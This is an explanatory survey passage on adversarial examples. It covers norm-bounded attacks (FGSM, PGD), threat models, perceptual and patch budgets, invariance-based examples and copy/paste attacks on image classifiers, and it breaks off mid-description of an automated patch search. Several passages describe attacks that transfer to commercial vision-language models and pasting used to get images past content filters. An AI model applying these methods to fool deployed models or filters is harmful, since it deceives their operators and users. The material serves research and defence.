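# Adversarial examples beyond norm-bounded perturbations: construction, detection, transfer and defence

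## Adversarial examples and the norm-bounded standard

An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known ones are photographs with added noise so faint that a person sees the same picture, but the model names a different object. An attacker can also paste part of one photograph into another, shift the colours, bend the outline of an object, or pad a malicious file with harmless code. Most research has studied the faint-noise kind, in which the change must stay within a size limit, measured by a mathematical function called a norm. The other kinds are easiest to understand by comparison with it.

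Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces such attacks to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that linear spam filters had adversarial examples. In 2013 two teams, led by Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, independently found how to build them by following a model's gradients. Szegedy's team introduced the name, which at first meant an ordinary image with a small change. Goodfellow (2018), a member of that team, later argued in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* for the broader meaning used here, in which the attacker's intention matters and the size of the change does not. On this definition an adversarial example can fail, so it makes sense to speak of an attack success rate, the share of attempted examples that cause the intended error.

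### Images, classifiers and distances

A digital image is a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each number as one of 256 levels, so researchers tend to state perturbation budgets in steps of 1/255.

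A classifier is a function from such a list to a label. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the label is the class with the largest. The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class: about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 3 when it is 0.05. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss over many labelled images, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts one image to raise the loss.

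How far has the image moved? Take an "image" of three numbers, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and suppose an attacker turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The change is (0.3, 0, −0.4), and three measures of its size are in common use:

- The ℓ0 norm counts the numbers that changed. Here it is 2.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.3² + 0² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, whatever happens to the rest. Here it is 0.4.

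A different change, (0.1, 0.1, −0.1), has an ℓ0 norm of 3, an ℓ2 norm of about 0.17 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1. It is larger than the first change under ℓ0 but smaller under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. (For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels under ℓ0, not changed numbers.) The ℓ2 norm is the p = 2 case of the ℓp norm, ‖v‖ₚ = (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and the ℓ∞ norm is the limit as p grows. ℓ0 is called a norm, although it is not strictly one.

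### The standard problem

Write x for the original image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and ε for the perturbation budget, the limit on how much the attacker may change. The standard problem is then:

maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Every number in x′ must also stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image. The set of permitted x′ is the "ball" of radius ε around x. This version is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t and lowers the loss for t. Szegedy's team had instead looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen label. Both forms are still in use, but the fixed budget suits benchmarks better because every attack and defence is then tested on the same ball.

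Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the first cheap way to attack the problem under ℓ∞, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each number in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every number by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the gradient at (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) is (2.0, −0.1, 0.5) and ε is 0.03, the result is (0.23, 0.47, 0.93). The second number moves as far as the others, even though the loss hardly depends on it, because ℓ∞ limits each number separately and moving one less would not let another move more.

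Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small changes can do damage. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, a change of ε per input that matches the sign of every weight shifts the sum by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε is fixed. If all 150,528 weights have magnitude 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the matched change shifts the sum by about 47. Random noise of the same size per input typically shifts it by about 0.12, because most of the individual effects cancel out.

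The shortcut worked on neural networks even though they are not linear. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%. Their best-known illustration changed the label that GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. It used an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

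One step is a crude search, because the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The search starts at a random point x₀ inside the ball. Each step has size α, and Proj puts the image back in the ball if the step has left it. Under ℓ∞ the projection is just clipping: any number more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give the version for any ℓp norm, which replaces the sign with whichever direction of unit length raises the loss fastest. For ℓ2 that is the gradient divided by its own length, and the projection shrinks an overlong change back to length ε. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word. The name comes from treating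 it as descent on the negative loss.)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the reference attack. For training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. To test whether the search gets stuck in poor local maxima, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better on similar networks. It does not prove that the ball contains no worse perturbation, so a failed attack does not establish that an image is safe.

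Even a small ℓ∞ ball contains a vast number of images. With ε = 8/255, each of the 150,528 colour values in a mid-toned 224 × 224 photograph can take up to 17 levels, so the number of permitted images has more than 185,000 digits. If every value changes by the full budget, the ℓ2 length of the change is √150,528 × 8/255, or about 12.2. Turning a 7 × 7 square of pixels from black to white gives almost the same ℓ2 length, √147 ≈ 12.1. The choice of norm therefore determines which images count as close to the original. Under ℓ2, a faint change across the whole image is about the same size as the small white square, but under ℓ∞ the square is about 32 times the budget.

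### The vocabulary of attack and defence

A threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access, though some attackers can send the model inputs and see its outputs. Usage of these terms varies, and Goodfellow asks authors to state exactly what access they allow.

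A black-box attacker can build an adversarial example using gradients from a surrogate, a model whose parameters are available, and then present it to the target, the model under attack. Success against the target is called transfer. Researchers now use this method, with nearly the same mathematics, against commercial vision-language models, which take in an image and answer in text. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) looks for a change with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε that makes one image resemble another to several surrogate encoders, the components that turn images into features. Starting from the output of a trained network, the search succeeded 63.4% of the time across six models after 50 gradient steps, against 61.6% after 300 steps from a random start. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports success rates of up to 93% on commercial models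 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without querying the target while building the image, where success means that the model describes the attacker's chosen scene instead of the one in the picture.

On the defending side, a detector is a test that flags suspicious inputs before or alongside the classifier. Adversarial training works on the classifier itself: during training, the defender keeps generating adversarial examples against the current model and trains on them with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem inside a problem:

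minimise over the parameters θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ ]

The inner part is the attack and the outer part is ordinary training. The inner attack has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, and cut the error on examples from that same method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, networks trained this way overfit to one-step examples and had no resistance to projected gradient descent, a multi-step attack. Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained on the multi-step attack, scored 87.3% on benign images (ones not built to cause an error), compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. It scored 56.1% against the one-step attack and 45.8% against twenty steps of projected gradient descent.

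Those figures have improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, with ordinary models on the same tasks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 scores 93.6% on benign images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The best ordinary model scores 99.5% on benign images. The most robust model therefore still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images when attacked within the budget it was trained to withstand.

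An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence or detector it faces. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker must build the attack after the defender has completely specified the defence, because a defender who moves second can train on the attack. Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen published defences they examined, mostly with simpler attacks than the original papers had used. Nearly all of these defences had already faced attacks that the defences' designers considered adaptive.

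### Why the norm became the standard

Scoring a classifier on altered images requires correct labels, and paying people to label every image is slow and expensive. With a norm ball, researchers can instead assume that an altered image x′ has the same label as the original x if the two are close enough. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) calls this "label propagation". According to Goodfellow, this was the real purpose of the norm, and ε should be as large as it can be without changing the true class. Many readers mistakenly thought the aim was to make the change invisible.

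Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, place more emphasis on appearance. Swapping a picture of a cat for one of a dog changes the model's answer but teaches us nothing, so researchers ruled out such swaps by using the norm as a proxy for "looks the same". On either account, the norm has to exclude changes that turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

Goodfellow used handwritten digits to show why ℓ∞ separates harmless noise from a change of digit better than ℓ2 does. With the 1s excluded, the closest two digits from different classes under ℓ2 were a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel left a 4 plainly recognisable but moved it 4.8 from the original. An ℓ2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 would therefore also include the 9. Under ℓ∞, the noisy 4 was only 0.3 from the original, while the nearest digit of another class was 0.76 away.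 Because ℓ∞ caps the change to each pixel, an attacker cannot concentrate the whole perturbation in a few strokes.

Norm bounds also became standard because they are convenient. Computing an ℓ∞ distance takes one subtraction per number, projection only requires clipping, and laboratories that use the same dataset and the same ε can put their results in one table. RobustBench compares results this way at a few fixed budgets: ℓ∞ of 8/255 or ℓ2 of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ of 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

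Researchers have used norm bounds knowing that they only approximate human perception. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric matches it perfectly, and the assumption that a perturbation leaves the true label unchanged can fail even inside the usual norm balls. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites experiments that put the ceiling for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images fool people too. Goodfellow called the norm-bounded setting a "toy game", useful for basic research even though real attackers have no reason to stay inside the ball. The hope was that solutions to it would carry over to harder problems. Rando and colleagues treat robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, and they describe even that problem as "largely unsolved".

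## Threat models: what can be bounded instead of a norm

A norm ball limits how far an attacker may move a list of pixel values. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match works under a different limit: they can crop the picture, tilt it or film it off a television screen, as long as the audience can still follow the fight. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Justin Gilmer and colleagues start from cases like this one. They ask whether the attacker chooses the input to start from, and what must still be true of the input that the model receives. The answers give five "action spaces":

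- *Indistinguishable perturbation*: the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the ordinary data, and a person must be unable to tell the altered version from the original.
- *Content-preserving perturbation*: the attacker again receives the starting input, but may make any change that keeps its content. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
- *Non-suspicious input*: the attacker may build anything that a person would take for a real input.
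- *Content-constrained input*: the attacker may build anything that carries the required content or function, such as a picture of some cat or a piece of malware that still runs.
- *Unconstrained input*: the attacker may submit anything at all.

Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter is a content-preserving attack, and the viewers want it to succeed. For non-suspicious inputs, Gilmer and colleagues imagine a site that has banned a group of people. Cameras compare every visitor with a database of the banned people's faces, while guards who do not know those faces watch for odd behaviour. A banned person can use any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. Email spam is content-constrained because the message has to deliver its advertisement. Spammers have drawn whole images from scratch to get past filters, so there is no original to measure a distance from. A thief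 trying to open a stolen phone that uses face recognition is unconstrained, since nobody else is looking.

Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing scenario for indistinguishable perturbations. Subtlety often helps attackers, for instance by delaying their capture, but an attacker who cannot find an invisible change can usually use a visible one or a different starting input. The right category depends as much on the surroundings as on the model. Without the guards, for example, the banned visitors would also be unconstrained.

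The norm ball comes closest to the indistinguishable case, the one without an attack scenario. Papers often motivate it with the example of a stop sign whose subtle pattern fools a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could more easily knock the sign over. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this attack easier because it often raises the error rate on such images, as it did for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

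Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees on this point in the same paper, arguing that the number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can easily find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. The fast gradient sign method produces only one point per image, a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, but most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it. How much accuracy on ordinary inputs is worth giving up then depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

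### The permitted set

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, write the attacker's problem in a form that covers the ball and its alternatives:

maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ in S(x)

S(x) is the set of inputs that count as equivalent to x. The norm ball is the special case S(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε}. Projected gradient descent also applies to other sets if one can compute the projection back into the set. For content-preserving attacks in general, no known formula describes S(x). The three action spaces without a starting input have no x, so the correct label has to come from a person or from the payload.

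The definition of S(x) does not show whether the set contains an input that the model gets wrong, or whether an attacker could find one. Experiments are needed to establish which attacks work. From the definitions alone, we can conclude only that if one set contains another, the worst case over the larger set is at least as bad. Gilmer and colleagues use this to check published tests. They call it "hardness inversion" when a defence scores better against a strictly more powerful attacker, and it means that the search for attacks was too weak.

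The main budgets that researchers use to describe S(x) are:

| Budget | What the attacker may produce | Unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation and shift | The original image, turned and moved | Degrees and pixels |
| Smoothness of a deformation | The original with each pixel displaced, where neighbours move almost together | Total difference between neighbouring displacements |
| Perceptual distance | Any image with similar features inside a chosen neural network | Distance between features |
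| Wasserstein distance | Any image made by moving brightness around | Brightness × distance moved |
| Patch area | The original with one region replaced | Share of the pixels |
| Number of edits | The original text with some words or characters changed | Words or characters |
| Added bytes | The original file with extra material that does not alter its function | Bytes |
| Norm in latent space | Outputs of a generative model near a reference point | Length of a list of latent numbers |

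Three numbers are enough to describe a rotation and shift: an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance. If the attacker may rotate an image by up to 30 whole degrees in either direction and shift it by up to 3 whole pixels either way along each axis, there are 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 candidates, few enough to try them all. Trying many candidates is also a safer test than using a gradient-based search. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that gradient-based searches, though dependable inside a norm ball, do not reliably find the worst rotation or shift.

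A free deformation gives every pixel p its own displacement f(p), or 100,352 numbers for a 224 × 224 image. One way to limit it is to keep the sum of ‖f(p) − f(q)‖ over all neighbouring pixels p and q small. This sum is zero when the whole image moves sideways, because all the displacements are equal, but large when the pixels are scattered.

The Wasserstein distance between two images measures how much brightness has to be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) first scales each image so that its brightness sums to 1. The distance is then the smallest possible total, over all moves, of the amount moved times how far it moves. Moving all of a white pixel's brightness one pixel to the right therefore counts the same as moving a tenth of it ten pixels. Under ℓ∞, the first change is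 the largest possible and ten times the size of the second. A Wasserstein bound of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel.

According to *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020), the Wasserstein distance, unlike the ℓ2 distance, grows roughly in line with the strength of common real-world perturbations. Computing an exact transport plan takes a lot of computation because it needs a variable for every pair of pixels, about a million for a 32 × 32 greyscale image. Wong and colleagues therefore approximate the projection onto the Wasserstein ball and let brightness move only to nearby pixels.

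### Distances computed by a network

The usual perceptual distance is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It compares what two images produce inside a trained network:

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗᵢ(x) − aₗᵢ(x′))‖²

Layer l of the network has a list of feature values at each position in an Hₗ × Wₗ grid. The formula scales the list at position i to Euclidean length 1, which gives aₗᵢ. It then subtracts one image's scaled list from the other's, multiplies the difference entry by entry (⊙) by the weights wₗ, and squares the length of the result. Finally, it averages these squared lengths over the positions in each layer and adds up the layer averages. If the two scaled lists at a position are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) and the weights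 are 1, that position contributes 0.08 before averaging.

Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements to test whether such distances match what people see. In the main test, people saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and picked the copy closer to the original. Distances from three standard networks, before any tuning on the judgements, agreed with people 67.0% to 68.9% of the time. ℓ2 agreed with them 63.2% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, so the networks closed roughly a third to a half of the gap between ℓ2 and human agreement.

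*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses LPIPS as an attack budget. It sets the weights to 1 and takes the square root of the sum, so that LPIPS becomes the Euclidean distance between two feature vectors. Defences can use the same budget in training. However, the budget relies on a neural network to measure whether an attack on neural networks is small, a problem Gilmer and colleagues had raised two years earlier. To address this, Laidlaw and colleagues asked people how visible seven types of adversarial change were, including recolouring and deformation. LPIPS tracked the answers well across all seven.

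A latent budget lets a network generate the whole set of allowed images. Wong and Kolter train a generator g on pairs of images, such as the same room under two lighting conditions, and define S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}. The norm limits a short code z that controls the lighting, rather than limiting the pixel values directly. They want the set to contain a close copy of each real altered image and to give those images a high probability. They prove that a conditional variational autoencoder, a common type of generator, has both properties if its training succeeds well enough. Neither property guarantees that every image in the set keeps its correct label, so a generator could satisfy both and still produce some images of something else.

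### Text, files and network traffic

In text, a budget might allow the attacker to replace five words with approved synonyms. In a program file, it might allow 10,000 extra bytes in a place that the computer never executes. Raw norms are poorly suited to such changes. Adding bytes changes the file's length, so the two versions can't be compared entry by entry, and changing one byte of working code by the smallest possible amount can break the program. Adding only unexecuted bytes preserves the program's function by construction, so the threat model doesn't need a distance as a proxy for preserved function.

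*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes the ℓp norm as often just an arbitrary limit on the attacker when the data are not images. For network traffic, it instead learns from data how each class behaves. The attack must keep features such as the packet rate within the bounds observed for the relevant class, and it moves any candidate outside them back in.

### A patch compared with a ball

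A 40 × 40 patch pasted into a 224 × 224 photograph covers 1,600 of 50,176 pixels, or 3.2%, and contains 4,800 colour values. If those values change by 0.3 on average, the ℓ2 length of the change is 0.3 × √4,800, or about 21, when the changes are equal in size, and longer when they are not. Every image in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 is within an ℓ2 distance of 12.2 from the original, so the patched photograph is well outside the ball. At least one of its values has changed by more than nine times the ℓ∞ limit.

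A larger norm ball would also admit changes that replace the object in the image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple and the hermit crab in another with a strawberry. The ℓ2 changes were 19 and 22, respectively. An ℓ2 ball of radius 21 would admit both the patch, which can leave the bird in full view, and the pineapple, which removes it.

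A limit on patch area has a similar weakness, because a patch covering 3.2% of the image can completely hide a small object. So the attacker must also leave the labelled object visible, which is a condition on content. For this reason, Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish a perceptual threat model, limited to changes that people cannot see, from an unrestricted one, which includes any image that people label one way and the classifier another. Adversarial patches can be plainly visible, so they may belong only to the unrestricted model. Contests that use the unrestricted model have needed people to judge the entries.

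### Does a small norm mean a similar image?

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, distinguish whether closeness under a norm is necessary for similarity from whether it is sufficient. It is *necessary* if every image that looks similar to the original lies inside the norm ball, and *sufficient* if every image inside the ball looks similar.

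Two images can look alike without being close under an ℓp norm. Sharif and colleagues took two slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images, a dog that a network classified as a cat and a horse that it classified as a truck. Both look much like the originals, yet at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed in each, and the largest single change was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. For most images, even a one-pixel shift, which a person would barely notice, is a large change under any ℓp norm.

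For sufficiency they recruited 399 people online and asked them to label small images. Separate groups saw unaltered images, images altered to fool a network, and images altered within a similar budget to fool both a network and people. The networks were the two hardened ones that Mądry and colleagues had published. People chose the correct label this often:

| Images and budget | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool both |
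| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, ℓ0 of under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the 3% images by hand, changing about 35 of a digit's 784 pixels, and people were confident in their wrong answers. A few such counterexamples refute the claim that every image in the ball looks similar, but they do not show that published attacks usually produce such images. The middle column suggests that most do not. The CIFAR-10 budgets were also large. The ℓ2 budget of 6 is twelve times the RobustBench limit, and the ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 is about three times the limit for that norm. Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller budgets might make it impossible to fool people, but note that the attacks on the network might then fail as well.

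Older similarity scores fail in both ways too. SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity with a maximum of 1, gives the slightly rotated horse only 0.36 but gives two portraits with different people's faces 0.95. Combining measures can worsen either failure. Requiring an image to pass two tests that each reject some similar images excludes even more similar images, while accepting an image that passes either of two lax tests lets more dissimilar images through.

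### Models that ignore what matters

If the norm ball contains images whose true label has changed, a model trained to give one answer throughout the ball learns to misclassify them. In these invariance-based adversarial examples, the attacker changes what the picture shows, but the model's prediction stays the same. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) shows that the class content of almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet image can be altered without changing the network's hidden activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) shows that training for robustness under an ℓp norm makes a model more vulnerable to these examples than an undefended one.

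Tramèr and colleagues give a formal argument that no choice of ε avoids the problem. A distance is aligned with a task if, for every image, all images with the same true label are closer than any image with a different one. If the distance is not aligned at an image x, some image x₂ with a different label is closer to x than some image x₁ with the same label. When ε is too small to reach x₂, a model robust within ε may still get x₁ wrong. When ε is large enough to reach x₂, the model must give x₂ the label of x, which is wrong.

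A better distance could in principle be aligned with the task, but building one is as hard as solving the task. With an aligned distance, one could classify every image correctly by storing one labelled example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. LPIPS can improve on ℓ2, but no existing distance is aligned with a task that nobody can yet solve perfectly.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on handwritten digits. Their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the budget. One of the team also drew 50 altered digits by hand. An example counted as a success if at least 70% of human raters gave it the same new label. Within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the success rate was 37% for the automated examples and 88% for the handmade ones. At 0.3, the rates were 21%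 and 26%.

One defence is proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the handmade examples within that limit, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it assumes the original label stays correct for every image within the limit. Among successful automated examples at 0.3, an undefended network's labels matched people's on 33%, while those of a network adversarially trained against changes of that size matched on none.

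Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a model can ignore the shape of a digit and still score well on ordinary tests by relying on accidental cues in the data. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than one half helps to predict whether a digit is an 8. Most pixels are close to black or white, so a change of 0.4 rarely moves one across that threshold. A model that relies on this cue resists noise very well, but it can miss a change in the digit's shape, such as a redrawn stroke.

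These results also weaken the case for ℓ∞ that Goodfellow made with digits, because the distance between images in a dataset overstates how far an image must move before its label can change. Under ℓ∞, the nearest real digit of another class was 0.76 away, but a person can draw one within 0.4. Under ℓ0, the nearest real pair of different classes differed in 63 pixels, but half of the successful automated examples changed 25 or fewer.

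It is less clear how much of this applies to photographs at today's budgets. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because they were the only images on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes. They expected the trade-off to appear elsewhere as models improved, and cite earlier work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255, four times the RobustBench budget for ImageNet, could make a cat look like a shower-curtain print. On digits, even models trained for budgets below 0.1 did worse on the altered images than undefended models did.

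### The case for keeping the ball

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say the ball lets researchers compare methods quantitatively, but they also call robustness inside it necessary but not sufficient. They mean that a model which fails on faint noise cannot be robust in general. This does not contradict Sharif and colleagues, who use "necessary" about similarity between images. Given the invariance results, a failure inside the ball is conclusive only if the ball is small enough that the true label stays the same throughout it.

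Passing a norm-bounded test shows much less than failing one. Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They let an attacker change only background pixels, but by any amount. Every digit stayed readable, yet the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single random straight line across the image also fooled the classifier, typically within six tries and with no knowledge of the model.

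The 2025 argument mainly concerns the move to language models. Attackers there may usually submit any text, so no starting input limits what counts as a fair attack. A request to repeat a harmful sentence, for example, produces harmful output but reveals no new weakness. Automated searches consistently find worse cases than people do inside a norm ball, but people still did better against language models, so a defender could not just run a strong automated attack and report the score. Rando and colleagues conclude that comparisons between defences lose their meaning without agreed limits. They acknowledge a rival view that the field looks messier because it has finally taken on real security problems.

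For images and files, the strength of this argument depends on the budget. Limits on angle, patch area or added bytes are as exact as a norm, so two defences can be tested against the same set of allowed changes. Comparing defences becomes difficult when a person has to decide whether an input is suspicious or still shows the same thing. For such cases, Gilmer and colleagues suggest a compromise of collecting several families of changes that people agree preserve the content, training on some of them, and testing on the rest.

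## Experiments on pasting one natural image into another

A copy/paste attack inserts one natural image as a patch into another so that a model gives the wrong label. It is the simplest combined-content example, meaning an adversarial example that joins content from two or more benign inputs. The attacker chooses what to paste, how large to make it and where to put it, but leaves the pasted image otherwise unaltered. A person can therefore usually name what the attacker added, such as a traffic light, a cat or a company logo. (Blending two whole images also combines content, but leaves no patch to point at.)

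Most of this work comes from researchers who wanted to understand networks, not break them. If pasting a baseball into a picture of a whale makes a network classify it as a shark, the network has probably learned something odd about sharks. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) reports that people have also used pasting in practice, to get pornographic images past content filters by inserting other pictures into them.

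### Attacks designed by hand

The baseball comes from Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. An activation is the number a neuron outputs for a given input. Carter and colleagues ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these records on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into cells. For each cell, they generated a picture that would produce its average activations. The atlas shows, roughly, what the network can detect.

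They then compared pairs of classes by sorting the pictures by which class each supported more. One picture that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled the red stitching on a baseball. The network apparently used the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark". Similarly, pasting a steam locomotive into a photograph of a snorkel pushed the label towards "scuba diver", probably because the network used its locomotive detector to recognise metal air tanks. Noodles pasted into a frying pan moved the label towards "wok", though less strongly.

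To measure how often this works, Carter and colleagues tested ten patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 training photographs. The patches produced the intended label in about two in five photographs, or one in two if the attacker could choose the best corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise to check that the pasted object was not simply hiding the original one.

A year later, Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, named such inputs "copy-paste" adversarial examples to distinguish them from imperceptible changes. They described each neuron in a scene classifier by a logical formula, such as "water or river, and not blue", and looked for neurons that supported a class but responded to things unrelated to it. One neuron that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the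 label to "clean room". Mu and Andreas used the name more loosely than later researchers, since one of their examples only recoloured the water in a picture. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the formulas with short descriptions from a captioning model and reached similar conclusions.

These tools show what supports a class in general. They are less helpful for finding an object that turns one particular class into another. Casper and colleagues approached that problem by letting an optimiser suggest the object. They started with BigGAN, a network that generates images from a latent space, a compressed numerical representation. They then searched for a change δ to the generator's internal values that solves:

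minimise over δ the average of [ L(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target) + R ] over x, t and l

Here A generates a patch, distorts it by a random transformation t, such as a rotation or a blur, and pastes it at a random location l in a photograph x. C is the classifier, L is the loss for the target class, and R penalises fine-grained patterns. If every x is a photograph of a bee, the optimiser has to find a patch that works on bee photographs in general, wherever it is pasted.

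When the target was "fly", the patches contained brightly coloured circles that reminded someone looking at them of traffic lights. Pasting a real traffic light beside a bee took the network from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly". This also tested whether the circles explained the effect, because a photograph of a traffic light has the circles but lacks any hidden pattern that the optimiser might have put in a synthetic patch. Casper and colleagues also generated pictures to represent "fly" on its own, and found little in them that looked like a traffic light. The association apparently depends on the bee being there too.

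The examples prove that such attacks exist but give little evidence of how often they succeed. For most pairs of classes, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches, and they illustrated the results with the six photographs out of 50 on which the target confidence rose most.

### Automating the search

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person who looks at synthetic patches and thinks of traffic lights. Their method is called SNAFUE, for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. It needs white-box access to the target network, which was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For each pair of a source class and a target class, it works as follows:

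1. Train 30 synthetic patches with the generator and keep the ten that work best. A separate classifier steers them away from looking like the target class.
2. Run the ten patches and 265,457 natural images through the target network, and record the activations in the last layer before the class scores. This list of activations is the image's embedding.
3. Give more weight to activations that are consistent across the synthetic patches. If an activation has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its weight is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. If the standard deviation exceeds the mean, the weight is 0.
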